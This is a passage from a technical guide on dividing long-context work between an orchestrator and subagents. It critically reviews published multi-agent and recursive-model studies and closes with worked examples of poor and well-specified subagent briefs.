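This is positive when s is below 0.17 and negative when it is above. Kim and colleagues convert that threshold to a score of about 45%.

The direction makes sense, since an agent that rarely fails leaves few failures for others to repair, while the overhead of coordination remains. The exact figure is much less certain. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that range alone would put the crossing point anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to nearly 0.7 above.

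A more basic problem is that the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, so they are far from independent observations. When Kim and colleagues account for this, the p-value of the −0.236 term rises from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual limit of 0.05. They still call the threshold effect their most robust finding because the coefficient for the single agent's score stays significant by itself. But that coefficient is positive, so it shows that groups tend to do well where one agent does well, which is not evidence that adding agents stops helping.

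Kim and colleagues also checked the threshold on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it gave the right answer for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, or 94%. The published scores reproduce that count if the best of the four group designs represents "several agents" each time. A developer has to choose a design before seeing the results. With the orchestrator alone, the picture is lopsided:

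| Single agent's score | Cases | Orchestrator better | Equal | Orchestrator worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% or more | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Below 45% | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

So the rule is more useful as a warning against adding agents than as a reason to add them. Even the warning needs some caution, because each of these scores comes from 20 problems, so one problem changes a score by five points. A lucky run would make a single agent look both strong and hard to beat, which would produce part of the pattern even if the number of agents made no difference.

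In January, Kim and Liu (2026) reported in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* that their regression explained about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.513) across 180 configurations and four benchmarks. With two more benchmarks, R² fell to 0.373. A much simpler formula that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so all the measurements of how the agents coordinated add very little.

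It also picks the best design in 87% of cases held out from the fitting, but those cases come from the same benchmarks and models. For three newer models, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid would do best on BrowseComp-Plus. An orchestrator raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 44% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%. The older models gained almost nothing on average, so the table above may not hold for the models of late 2026. The data support little more than the journal version's description of the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

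### Error amplification

In another widely quoted finding from this work, Kim and Liu wrote that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while an orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, as a reader might easily assume, because single agents already failed 53% of the time on the original four benchmarks.

The two figures come from the runs' token records and estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The paper also defines a simpler measure, the failure rate of a group divided by that of a single agent, and reports a range of about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, independent agents succeeded 37.0% of the time and single agents 46.6%, so the independent agents failed 1.18 times as often. Orchestrated groups succeeded 46.3% of the time, so they failed about as often as single agents.

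The independent agents did worse than the orchestrated groups on five of the six benchmarks. Their outputs went straight into the final answer, with no step to compare them. Dividing the 40 reports among eight subagents and pasting their answers together would repeat that design.

### When the material fits in one window

None of these experiments varied the size of the context window. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) did, but in a simulation. A language model receives a list of subtasks and a map of which ones depend on the results of others. It writes a plan that assigns each subtask to an agent and specifies how much of each result to pass on. A program then steps through the plan and calculates how much information would survive, without any agent carrying out the work.

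The calculation follows fixed rules. A subtask can start when its agent is free and the results it needs are ready. If another agent produced one of those results, the program lowers that result's quality according to how much the plan cut from it, and halves its contribution if the plan omits the step of sending it. When an agent's stored material exceeds its context limit, the program compresses the material until it fits, which also lowers quality, more for some subtasks than for others. The plan's quality is the quality of its final subtasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

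Ren and colleagues compared one agent with several on the same 50 sets of subtasks at four context limits:

| Context limit (tokens) | One agent | Several agents | Advantage of several |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.423 | 0.725 | +0.302 |
| 32,000 | 0.649 | 0.821 | +0.172 |
| 64,000 | 0.792 | 0.852 | +0.060 |
| 128,000 | 0.852 | 0.859 | +0.007 |

Dividing the work avoids most of the repeated compression that a single agent with a small window has to do. This advantage nearly disappears with a large window, because the single agent seldom has to compress anything.

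The rules of the simulation more or less guarantee this result. In the simulation, a long context does harm only when it overflows, so an agent with 127,000 tokens in a 128,000-token window works as well as one with 1,000. Because the table leaves out any degradation before overflow, it doesn't show that 400,000 tokens of reports are safe in a million-token window. A developer can interpret the table more carefully by replacing the advertised window with the model's effective context length on the task. The simulated agents also never make conflicting decisions, so the simulation doesn't test Yan's main objection.

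To validate the simulator, Ren and colleagues compared its scores for six models with the quality of real runs in Claude Code. The correlation was 0.816 (p = 0.047), but with so few models it depends heavily on which ones are included. It falls to 0.421 (p = 0.50) without the small Doubao model and rises to 0.949 without GLM-5.1. The comparison also tests only whether the simulator ranks models correctly as planners, not the claim that matters here, that several real agents lose their advantage over one as the window grows.

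The simulation gives stronger evidence about hand-offs. With 10 subtasks, the models' plans left out fewer than 0.5 necessary transfers on average. With 100 subtasks, the averages ranged from 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 22.7 for Doubao. Ren and colleagues then took the plans for 20 real tasks and added one missing transfer to each plan where the simulator found a useful one. The average quality of the real results rose from 3.75 to 4.15 out of 5. So a developer who divides a task with many links between its parts can expect to lose some of those links, and the loss affects real results too.

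A small experiment also suggests that dividing a task gains little when everything fits in one context window. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* (2026) compared two designs for decision support on a simulated Mars rover. One gave a single model the whole scenario, and the other divided it among agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning. The single model was much faster and used far fewer tokens. It was also slightly more accurate, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

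### Four questions, in order

These studies suggest what to ask about a task and in what order, though they don't provide a formula. Questions that need only a description of the task come first, because a "no" at that stage can save the trouble of building anything.

1. Can an agent finish each part without the results of the others? If it can't, keep one agent, or divide only the stretch of work where it can.
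2. After the single-context remedies, does any one call still need more text than the model handles reliably? If not, shorter contexts have nothing to improve, and the main reason left for dividing the reading is speed.
3. How well does the single agent do, and how many of its errors disappear with a trimmed prompt? If few do, subagents would add hand-off losses without removing much.
4. Do the parts have to agree on anything that the brief can't settle beforehand? If so, let subagents read, but leave those decisions and the final text to one agent.

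For the 40 reports, the answer to the first question is mostly yes. The exception is a report that corrects another. If the orchestrator knows about the correction, it can give both reports to the same subagent.

The answer to the second question depends on the remedies, clearing and note-taking. If the model is reliable at the roughly 60,000 tokens they leave in context, the case for subagents is already weak.

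For the third question, the earlier scores were 38 with clearing and notes and 39 with the trimmed prompt, so only one remaining error is due to the context. If clearing and notes had raised the score only from 30 to 31, there would be eight such errors, and subagents would be worth trying. The 45% threshold is little help here because the agent's score depends on the grading. The original agent scores 75% if each fact is graded separately, but zero if the task succeeds only when all 40 facts are right. The trimmed prompt is a better guide because it measures the possible gain on the task itself.

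The subagents only have to use the same year, currency and definition of revenue, and the brief can state all three, so the 40 reports can be divided safely among them. Whether they should be divided depends on how well the simpler remedies worked, or on how much the user minds waiting for one agent to read them all.

Now suppose that the 40 documents are successive amendments to one contract, each again 10,000 tokens long, and the user wants the contract as it stands today. The answer to the first question is different, because amendment 17 may delete clause 12(b) after amendment 9 has renumbered the clauses. A subagent that starts at amendment 16 can't tell which clause to delete. It could copy the instruction into its return and leave the orchestrator to apply it, but if the amendments are mostly such instructions, the return will be nearly as long as the amendments themselves.

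The single agent doesn't need a long context for this either. If the current contract is 20,000 tokens long, the agent can keep it in a file, open one amendment, make the changes, clear the amendment and go on to the next. Its context peaks at little more than 30,000 tokens, provided the program also clears old copies of the contract. The parts of the work also have to agree closely, because one amendment may define a term that appears in clauses another rewrites, and a brief written at the start can't account for that.

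The danger in this task is that a mistake at amendment 5 will carry through the remaining 35, and dividing the reading wouldn't prevent that. A check after each amendment would help, and so would a second agent that compares the finished contract with the amendments in a fresh context and reports discrepancies. Cognition uses a similar arrangement for code, in which one agent does all the writing and another reviews it.

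## Choose how much each subagent reads and who makes the division

The 40 reports could go to two subagents or to 40, and either a fixed rule or a model could assign them. Smaller portions reduce errors from long contexts, but they also separate passages that belong together and give the orchestrator more results to combine.

### How small to make the portions

Suppose a single agent with all 400,000 tokens in its context misses 20% of the 40 facts and so finds 32. Suppose also that subagents with 50,000 tokens each miss 2.5%, so eight of them find 39. If the hand-offs then lose 5% of those, about 37 facts, or 93% of the total, reach the final table. The hand-offs would have to lose seven of the 39 facts, about 18%, to bring the subagents down to the single agent's result.

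Whether even smaller portions would help depends on the links between reports. The table below extends the example with invented figures, on the assumption that the share of missed facts is proportional to the length each agent reads and that hand-offs lose 5% regardless of the number of subagents. In the last two columns, one report in ten also contains a figure that another report corrects, and only an agent that reads both reports gets it right. Each entry is the percentage of facts that are correct.

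| Subagents | Tokens each reads | No corrections | Correction is in the next report | Correction is in any other report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (one agent) | 400,000 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 85.5 | 85.3 | 81.1 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 90.3 | 89.6 | 83.3 |
| 8 | 50,000 | 92.6 | 91.0 | 84.3 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 94.1 | 89.5 | 84.9 |
| 40 | 10,000 | 94.5 | 85.1 | 85.1 |

When no report corrects another, smaller portions are always better, but going from eight subagents to 40 gains only two points. If each correction is in the next report, eight subagents do best, because 40 would separate every report from its correction. If the correction can be anywhere, even two subagents separate about half of the pairs, and dividing never gains much more than five points. A developer can often do better by sorting the reports by company first, which puts each correction next to the report it corrects.

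### Three sources of error

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, split the loss from dividing a text into three factors:

share of the ideal score kept = task × combination × reading

- The task factor is the score that the best possible orchestrator could get from perfect returns, as a share of the ideal score. It is low when the answer depends on links between portions.
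- The combination factor is the score that the actual orchestrator gets from perfect returns, as a share of what the best possible one would get.
- The reading factor is the score the orchestrator gets from the subagents' actual returns, as a share of what it would get from perfect ones. It falls as portions get longer and confuse the subagents.

In the first example, the reading factor is 0.975 and the other two multiply to 0.95. The formula is true by definition, so it doesn't predict anything, and a developer can't measure the three factors from a normal run. A developer can separate reading from the other two by writing correct returns by hand for a few test cases and giving them to the orchestrator. Any errors that remain come from the division or the combination.

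A division can fail even when every subagent reads its portion perfectly. One of Xu's tasks is to find the second-smallest number in a long list. If each subagent returns only the second-smallest number in its portion, the orchestrator won't receive the right answer when the two smallest numbers overall are in different portions. Each subagent has to return its two smallest numbers. Xu and colleagues had a planning model rewrite the question this way for the subagents, and the rewritten prompts scored higher than prompts that repeated the original question.

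They also prove that dividing a long enough text produces less loss than having a single agent read it all, under two conditions. The single agent's loss must grow faster than in proportion to the text's length, and each fixed-size portion must add no more than a limited loss. The total loss from dividing then grows at most in proportion to the length, so the single agent's loss eventually exceeds it. The proof doesn't establish the length at which this happens.

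Their data meet the first condition only partly. The proof measures loss as the negative logarithm of the score. When the text doubled from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, the loss of Llama 3.1 70B on looking up values grew twentyfold. But GPT-4o's loss on finding a number in a list grew by a factor of only 1.8, less than the text did.

A weaker condition is enough for the 40 reports. The proof covers a single answer that an error in any portion can damage, so the losses from different portions add up. When each fact counts separately, the errors average out, and dividing the reading helps if it saves more facts than the hand-offs lose.

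### Scores at different portion sizes

Xu and colleagues tested texts of 128,000 tokens in equal portions of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The same model served as the subagents and as the orchestrator. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, with all scores out of 100:

| Task | Whole text | 64,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value for a key | 15 | 91 | 100 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
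| Find the k-th smallest or largest number | 9 | 39 | 57 | 50 | 50 | 47 |
| Answer open questions | 56 | 41 | 63 | 56 | 55 | 44 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 23 | 31 | 26 | 33 | 46 | 15 |
| Summarise a book | 19 | 21 | 24 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Name a hidden speaker in a script | 18 | 17 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

A middle portion size did best for finding numbers, answering open questions and writing summaries, as in the invented example. Naming the hidden speaker got harder with smaller portions, because the clues are in how the characters talk to each other over the whole script. The multiple-choice scores vary irregularly, and guessing among four options would score 25, so we can't learn much about portion size from that row.

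On value look-up, dividing the whole text into two portions raised Llama's score from 15 to 91, the largest gain in the table. Xu and colleagues describe this as a task where neither length nor division matters much, but that holds only between portion sizes. Dividing the text also let weaker models beat a stronger one. On the number task, GPT-4o scored 33 with the whole text, while GPT-4o mini scored 55 and Llama 57 with their best portion sizes.

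These models date from 2024, and current ones can read much more before their performance drops, so the best portion is probably larger now. The method for finding the best size is more useful than the sizes. Xu and colleagues tested each candidate size on a few random documents and chose the one with the best average score. They report near-optimal results with three to five documents, but their figures support a larger sample. Across two tasks and three models, three documents led to the best possible score in one of six cases, five documents in four cases, and ten documents in five cases.

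### Fixed portions

A program can cut the text into equal portions without any judgement from a model, and it can't skip a portion or assign one twice. Xu and colleagues chose equal portions so that only length would vary between their experiments. *PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also uses fixed portions, and trains only the lead agent that questions the readers.

But a fixed cut ignores what the text is about, so it can fall in the middle of a table or between a claim and its exception. Overlapping the portions can only repair links between neighbouring passages. With 16,000-token portions, a 1,000-token overlap lowered Llama's score on open questions from 63 to 54 and left its hidden-speaker score at 7. For the 40 reports, cutting between reports avoids most of the problem.

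### Recursive Language Models

Fixed portions also treat every part of the text alike, even when most of it is irrelevant. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model look at the text and divide it by writing code. A recursive language model, or RLM, works like this:

1. The program stores the whole prompt as a variable in a Python session and adds a function that calls a language model.
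2. The main model receives only a description of that variable, such as its length, its opening words and how to read parts of it.
3. The main model writes code, which the session runs. The code can search the text, cut it up and call a model on any piece.
4. The program adds the code to the main model's context, along with the length and a short extract of whatever the code printed. Full results stay in variables.
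5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the code sets a variable called "Final", which becomes the answer.

A few lines of code could send each of the 40 reports to a model and collect the answers in a list, so no report would enter the main context. An ordinary orchestrator writes out every brief, which limits how many subagents it can start. A loop doesn't have this limit and could even compare every pair of reports, which takes 780 calls.

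The RLM prompt in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) offers one function for a single call, another for a batch of parallel calls, and others that start more RLMs. It also cuts off printed output at 20,000 characters, which discourages the model from printing the whole text into its own context.

Zhang and colleagues tested several recursion depths. At depth 0, the code can't call a model. At depth 1, it can make single model calls, which have no tools and so aren't full subagents. At greater depths, it can start RLMs that have their own sessions. The table shows GPT-5's scores, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the calls.

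| Method | Questions about code (23,000–4.2 million tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in context | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

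The first two tasks often overflowed GPT-5's window, which explains the low scores in the top row. The compaction agent was also at a disadvantage because the much weaker GPT-5-nano wrote its summaries.

The extra model calls at depth 1 added only three or four points over depth 0 on code questions and BrowseComp-Plus. Most of the gain there came from keeping the text outside the context and searching it with code, which a single agent can do. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus when it had the documents in a file.

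The calls mattered much more on OOLONG, where a model has to classify nearly every line and then count or compare the labels. Code alone can't judge what a line means, so without model calls the RLM had to rely on keywords. Adding the calls raised its score by 20 points, or about ten of the 50 questions. On OOLONG-Pairs, where the task is to find pairs of entries that meet a condition, each extra level of recursion also helped, though the test has only 20 questions.

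Qwen3-Coder, an open model, benefited less. On code questions it scored 66.0 without model calls and 56.0 with them. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 raised its BrowseComp-Plus score from 44.7 to 68.0 but lowered its OOLONG score from 48.0 to 26.0. Zhang and colleagues blame the drop on syntax errors in the model's code, which deeper recursion spreads to the calls below.

Even a strong model can choose a bad division. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 long reasoning problems made of linked subproblems. When the model ran as an RLM, its score rose from 36.6 to 93.0 on chess but fell from 26.0 to 5.6 on mathematics and from 40.4 to 11.0 on computer science. With hints on how to divide the problems, it scored 32.0 on mathematics and 46.0 on computer science. If a task comes up often and the developer knows a good way to divide it, the developer should therefore describe that division in the prompt.

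Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the work with two other open models, using 20 questions per condition and a single run. On OOLONG texts of up to about 65,000 tokens, Kimi K2 fell from 86.6 with the whole text to 60.0 at depth 1 and 55.0 at depth 2. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0 to 42.1, then fell to 33.7. But Wang notes that DeepSeek scored zero because of a formatting failure. It had found the answers but buried them in long explanations, so its rise to 42.1 is poor evidence that dividing the text improved its reading.

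The same two models always found a single hidden fact when given the whole text, but found it less often as RLMs. In one run at depth 2, the question asked for the "magic numbers" in the text, and DeepSeek gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28 and so on), answering from general knowledge instead of the document. Wang's results are too few to rank the methods, but they are consistent with the advice to keep one context when the model already performs well with it.

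### Training a small model to divide

RLMs use a skill that models already have, writing code. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) gave models a much simpler set-up with two tools, to see whether they could learn to divide a text themselves. *read_chunk* returns the text between two token positions, and *spawn_subagent* starts a copy of the model as a subagent. Each agent is limited to 8,000 tokens in total, including its instructions and output.

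Untrained models used these tools badly. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B delegated only occasionally. They sometimes tried to read a document longer than their context limit or passed the original question to a subagent unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 divided the document sensibly but far too often. It built huge trees of subagents, used up $300 on a test of 100 questions, and still counted too many items.

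Sandlund then trained the Qwen model on synthetic examples of good divisions. They teach it two main patterns:

- When order doesn't matter, as in counting, an agent splits its range in half and gives each half to a subagent. The splitting continues until a range is short enough to read, and then the parents add up the results level by level.
- When order matters, as in tracking a variable that keeps changing, an agent reads the next stretch, updates the running result, and hands that result and the rest of the document to a new subagent.

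The examples also teach it how to handle items at the edges of each agent's range. An agent is responsible for every item that starts in its range. If the last item is cut off, the agent reads 200 more tokens at a time until the item is complete, which is more precise than using a fixed overlap.

The training documents were 4,000 to 14,000 tokens long, while the test documents reached 320,000. GPT-5.4 had a million-token window and read each document whole, with medium reasoning. RULER, the other benchmark, tests finding hidden facts, tracking variables, counting words and answering questions. Scores are out of 100.

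| Document length | OOLONG, GPT-5.4 | OOLONG, trained Qwen | RULER, GPT-5.4 | RULER, trained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 71.8 | 60.6 | 95.4 | 94.9 |
| 20,000 | 66.6 | 54.0 | 93.8 | 94.9 |
| 40,000 | 60.0 | 53.5 | 95.4 | 92.9 |
| 80,000 | 53.9 | 56.1 | 95.4 | 88.5 |
| 160,000 | 55.6 | 46.4 | 92.9 | 86.8 |
| 320,000 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 95.4 | 85.8 |

Sandlund concludes that the small model is as strong as GPT-5.4 on OOLONG beyond 40,000 tokens. It scored two points higher than GPT-5.4 at 80,000 tokens, nine lower at 160,000 and one lower at 320,000. With 30 questions at each length, these scores are compatible with equal ability, but also with a sizeable gap in either direction. The result is still striking because the small model never had more than 8,000 tokens in its context window. However, its training tasks resemble the benchmarks in form, and GPT-5.4 got no comparable training.

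On RULER, the small model fell steadily behind. It found every hidden fact at every length, but its score for naming the most common words dropped from 100 to 18. The subagents kept their returns short by reporting only the most frequent words in their own portions. As filler diluted the common words, more of them dropped off these lists before the totals were added up. This hand-off loss grows with the length of the document. Halving 320,000 tokens until each portion is under 8,000 takes six rounds and creates 64 portions, each with its own reader, so a count passes through six levels of merging.

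Sandlund also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The results varied widely, and the model settled on simpler strategies that performed worse.

### Kimi's agent swarm

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, made reinforcement learning work for a larger system, an agent swarm. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which one orchestrator creates subagents during the task and gives each a role, a model, tools and a context. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how the orchestrator was trained to decide when to create subagents.

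They trained only the orchestrator and kept the subagents fixed. A right final answer doesn't prove that every subagent did well, and a wrong one doesn't prove that they all failed, so it is hard to know which subagents to reward. With fixed subagents, the orchestrator can treat their returns like the output of any other tool. Its reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × parallel + λ₂ × finish + performance

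The performance part depends on the quality of the final result. Using it alone led to what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself and so never tests whether delegating would have helped. The parallel part rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, but this also encourages it to start many with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The finish part counters this by rewarding subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the result counted.

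Moonshot also capped each run's critical steps, a measure of how long the run takes when subagents work at the same time. For each stage, the count adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent. Suppose reading a report takes two steps. One agent needs 80 steps for the 40 reports. If an orchestrator uses one step to start eight subagents with five reports each, the count is 1 + 10 = 11. If it gives one subagent 12 reports and the others four each, the count is 1 + 24 = 25, although the total work is the same. The orchestrator therefore learns to divide the work evenly and to add subagents only when doing so reduces the number of steps the slowest one takes.

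The measure rewards speed and ignores the total number of tokens. The training tasks also favor speed, because Moonshot designed them to be hard to finish one step at a time within the limits. An orchestrator trained this way should be good at wide searches, but its training gives no reason to trust it to leave a closely linked task undivided.

On searches for many separate items, the swarm raised K2.5's F1 score, which combines the share of required items found with the share of returned items that were correct, from 72.8% to 79.0%. It also finished up to 4.5 times as fast. Part of the gain may come from a weak comparison. According to the test notes in Kimi's launch announcement, most search benchmarks ran without clearing or compaction, and a run that outgrew the window counted as a failure. If the single agent ran under those conditions here, it could not clear or compact its context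 to avoid failing. The orchestrator and every subagent could also take 100 steps each, so the swarm could do far more searching.

K2.5 can run up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls. Its successor, K2.6, raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Moonshot has since released the much larger K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Kimi. The published gain of about six points is for K2.5.

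### More subagents

Adding subagents shortens what each one reads but lengthens what the orchestrator reads. If each return is 1,000 tokens long, 300 subagents send back 300,000 tokens, and the orchestrator's context becomes too long again. For 400,000 tokens of reports, 20 subagents keep the longest context as short as possible, because each subagent reads 20,000 tokens of reports and the orchestrator reads 20,000 tokens of returns. In general, the number of subagents that minimizes the longest context is the square root of the ratio of text length to return length.

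Shorter returns allow more subagents, but they leave out more, as Sandlund's word counts did. A middle layer of agents can combine the returns in groups, but each layer adds a hand-off where facts can be lost. If every layer loses 5% of the facts it receives, about 90% remain after two layers and 74% after six.

Adding subagents also makes it more likely that at least one fails. If each has a 2% chance of returning nothing usable, at least one fails in 15% of runs with eight subagents and 87% of runs with 100. The orchestrator has to notice the gap and send the work out again, as K2.6 does when a subagent fails or stalls. It also has to track more links between subtasks, which most models did poorly in the OrchBench simulation.

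These drawbacks are a reason to divide the 40 reports among as few subagents as possible while keeping each portion within the length the model reads reliably. If that length is a little over 100,000 tokens, four subagents are enough.

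## Brief the subagents and combine what they return

After choosing the portions, the orchestrator must tell each subagent what to look for and later combine their results into one answer. Facts can be lost at either step. Anthropic has published a detailed account of how its research system handles both steps.

### One run of Anthropic's research system

Research, a feature of Claude, answers open-ended questions by searching the web and the user's Google Workspace. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a run as follows:

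1. The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, plans its approach. It saves the plan outside its context, because the program cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.
2. It divides the question and writes a brief for each part.
3. It starts three to five subagents at once. Each one searches, judges what it has found, looks for gaps and chooses its next query.
4. Each subagent condenses its findings and returns them.
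5. The lead agent combines the returns and decides whether they are enough. If not, it starts more subagents or changes its plan.
6. A separate agent goes through the finished report and the documents, and marks where in the sources each claim comes from.

The lead agent waits for the whole group to finish before it continues, so one slow search delays everything. Because the lead agent can't correct the subagents while they work, and they can't consult one another, a mistake in a brief lasts for the whole round.

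Early versions of Anthropic's research system started 50 subagents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic then added rules to the lead agent's instructions about how much effort to put into each type of task. Finding a simple fact takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison takes two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may take more than ten subagents.

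The citation step can expose a claim that has no source, but it can't reveal that the subagents missed a company, because there is no claim about that company to check. Anthropic doesn't say how often the step finds unsupported claims or what happens to them.

### The 90.2% gain

On Anthropic's internal research test, a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4, with subagents on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. That percentage is relative, so it could mean a rise from 10 to 19 or from 50 to 95. In Anthropic's example, the task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided the task among subagents, and the system found the correct answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step after another, and failed.

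The subagents also did much more work. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so adding subagents nearly quadruples the total. Anthropic thinks these systems work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". In its analysis of BrowseComp results, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%.

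Anthropic doesn't say what counted as one observation in that analysis. The observations were more likely average scores for different set-ups than results on single questions. An agent often spends many tokens on a hard question and still fails, so 80% would be hard to believe for single questions. The analysis is also a correlation on a different test, so it doesn't show how much of the 90.2% came from extra tokens. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 was a bigger improvement than doubling the older model's token budget.

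Anthropic also doesn't disclose the number of questions behind the 90.2% figure, the actual scores, how much they varied between runs, whether the single agent could have spent as many tokens, or whether it cleared or compacted its context. The figure is good evidence that this system beat that particular single agent on broad searches, but it doesn't show that separate context windows were the reason.

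According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, an online summary of Anthropic's later guidance, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens but typically returns only 1,000 to 2,000. The company's October 2026 advice to merge many specialist subagents into one agent still allows subagents to read this way.

### What a brief needs

At first, Anthropic let its lead agent write briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others both researched 2025 supply chains. Each had followed the brief, which didn't specify a year or what the others were doing.

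Anthropic now wants every brief to include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. *Anthropic cookbook research agent prompts*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's published instructions, adds relevant background, key questions, suggested starting points and standards for sources. The standards address early agents' preference for websites designed to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and other more authoritative sources. Automated tests had missed this preference, but human testers noticed it.

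It's less obvious how much background to include. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, tested this with an orchestrator that does no research itself and can only delegate a subtask or finish. For each subtask it chooses the instructions, the background, the tools and the model. On 50 questions from GAIA, the researchers changed only the background. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

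| Background in the brief | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the instructions | 89.5 | 81.5 | 75.0 | 86.0 |
| The orchestrator's whole context | 94.7 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 84.0 |
| What the orchestrator selected | 100.0 | 88.9 | 75.0 | 96.0 |

Ruan and colleagues explain that subagents given no background lacked details from earlier steps, while those given all of it had to cope with irrelevant text. This is plausible, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. The results by level are consistent only with a sample of 19, 27 and 4 questions at the three levels, and the averages should then be 84%, 84% and 92%. Subagents given selected background would have answered 46 of the 50 questions correctly, compared with 42 for each alternative. Even if selecting the background gained four questions and lost none, chance would produce a split that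 uneven in one test out of eight.

In a larger comparison from the same work, the score depended heavily on the orchestrator. Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.0% on all 165 GAIA validation questions when it served as both orchestrator and subagents. With the small Qwen3-8B as orchestrator and the same subagents, the score fell to 57.0%. Training Qwen on about 2,000 example runs raised the score to 68.5%. The trained orchestrator also made 56% more attempts, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than better briefs.

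The output format matters as well as the input, at least in the Cornell and Microsoft study by Piriyakulkij and colleagues. They ran each package of task instructions both in a single agent's context and in a subagent. The packages supplied with their benchmark, SkillsBench, rarely specify a step's inputs or outputs. With these packages, the single agent matched or beat the subagents on every model. The researchers then had AI tools write new packages with explicit inputs and outputs for 64 of the 87 tasks. With the new packages, the subagents did better than the single agent, most clearly on smaller models. Peak context fell on most tasks for the stronger models, and total tokens rose.

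One of the new packages converts a security scanner's report into a table. Its description specifies three inputs (the report's path, the severity filter and the required columns) and the output, a list of records with eight named fields. An orchestrator can determine from the description what to send and what it will receive.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of specifying inputs and outputs, because the new packages also contained step-by-step procedures that the old ones often lacked. The procedures came from successful runs on the same tasks, so the subagents had unusually good instructions. Both ways of running a package had this advantage, so the comparison between them is fair, but the result may not carry over to a task that nobody has solved before.

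### A bad brief and a good one

Suppose an orchestrator has assigned reports 16 to 20 of the 40 to its fourth subagent. Here is a bad brief:

> Read reports 16 to 20 and find out how much revenue the companies made in 2025. Summarise your findings.

The subagent has to guess which financial year counts as 2025 and whether to use a restated figure. If a report gives no revenue, it may estimate one or take one from the web. Because it was asked to "summarise", it may also round the figures and omit the page numbers. Its response will probably read well, but the orchestrator won't be able to see these choices.

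After looking at two or three reports, as suggested earlier, the orchestrator could write a good brief instead:

> Objective: Find the 2025 revenue of the company in each of reports 16 to 20. The user wants one table comparing 40 companies. Other subagents are reading the other reports.
>
> Sources: Read only the files report-16 to report-20. Don't search the web.
>
> Definitions: "2025" means the financial year that ended in 2025. Use revenue for the whole group, including any business sold during the year. If a report gives both an original and a restated figure, use the restated one. Don't convert currencies.
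>
> Return: Save one record per report to returns-4.json, with the report number, company, revenue, currency and unit, end of the financial year, page, quotation, status and note. The quotation must include the heading that shows the year. The status is "found", "not found" or "unclear". Use the note for anything that could change this figure or another company's, such as a correction or a merger.
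>
> Stop: Finish when you have saved five records. Never estimate a missing figure. In your last message, give the file's path, the number of figures found and any problems.

This brief is about 300 tokens long, so eight come to roughly 2,400 tokens, compared with 400,000 tokens of reports. The briefs differ only in the report numbers and the file name. The sentence about the user's table helps with cases the orchestrator didn't foresee. For example, a bank may report several kinds of income but no line called revenue. A subagent told that its figure will sit next to 39 others has a reason to mark it "unclear".

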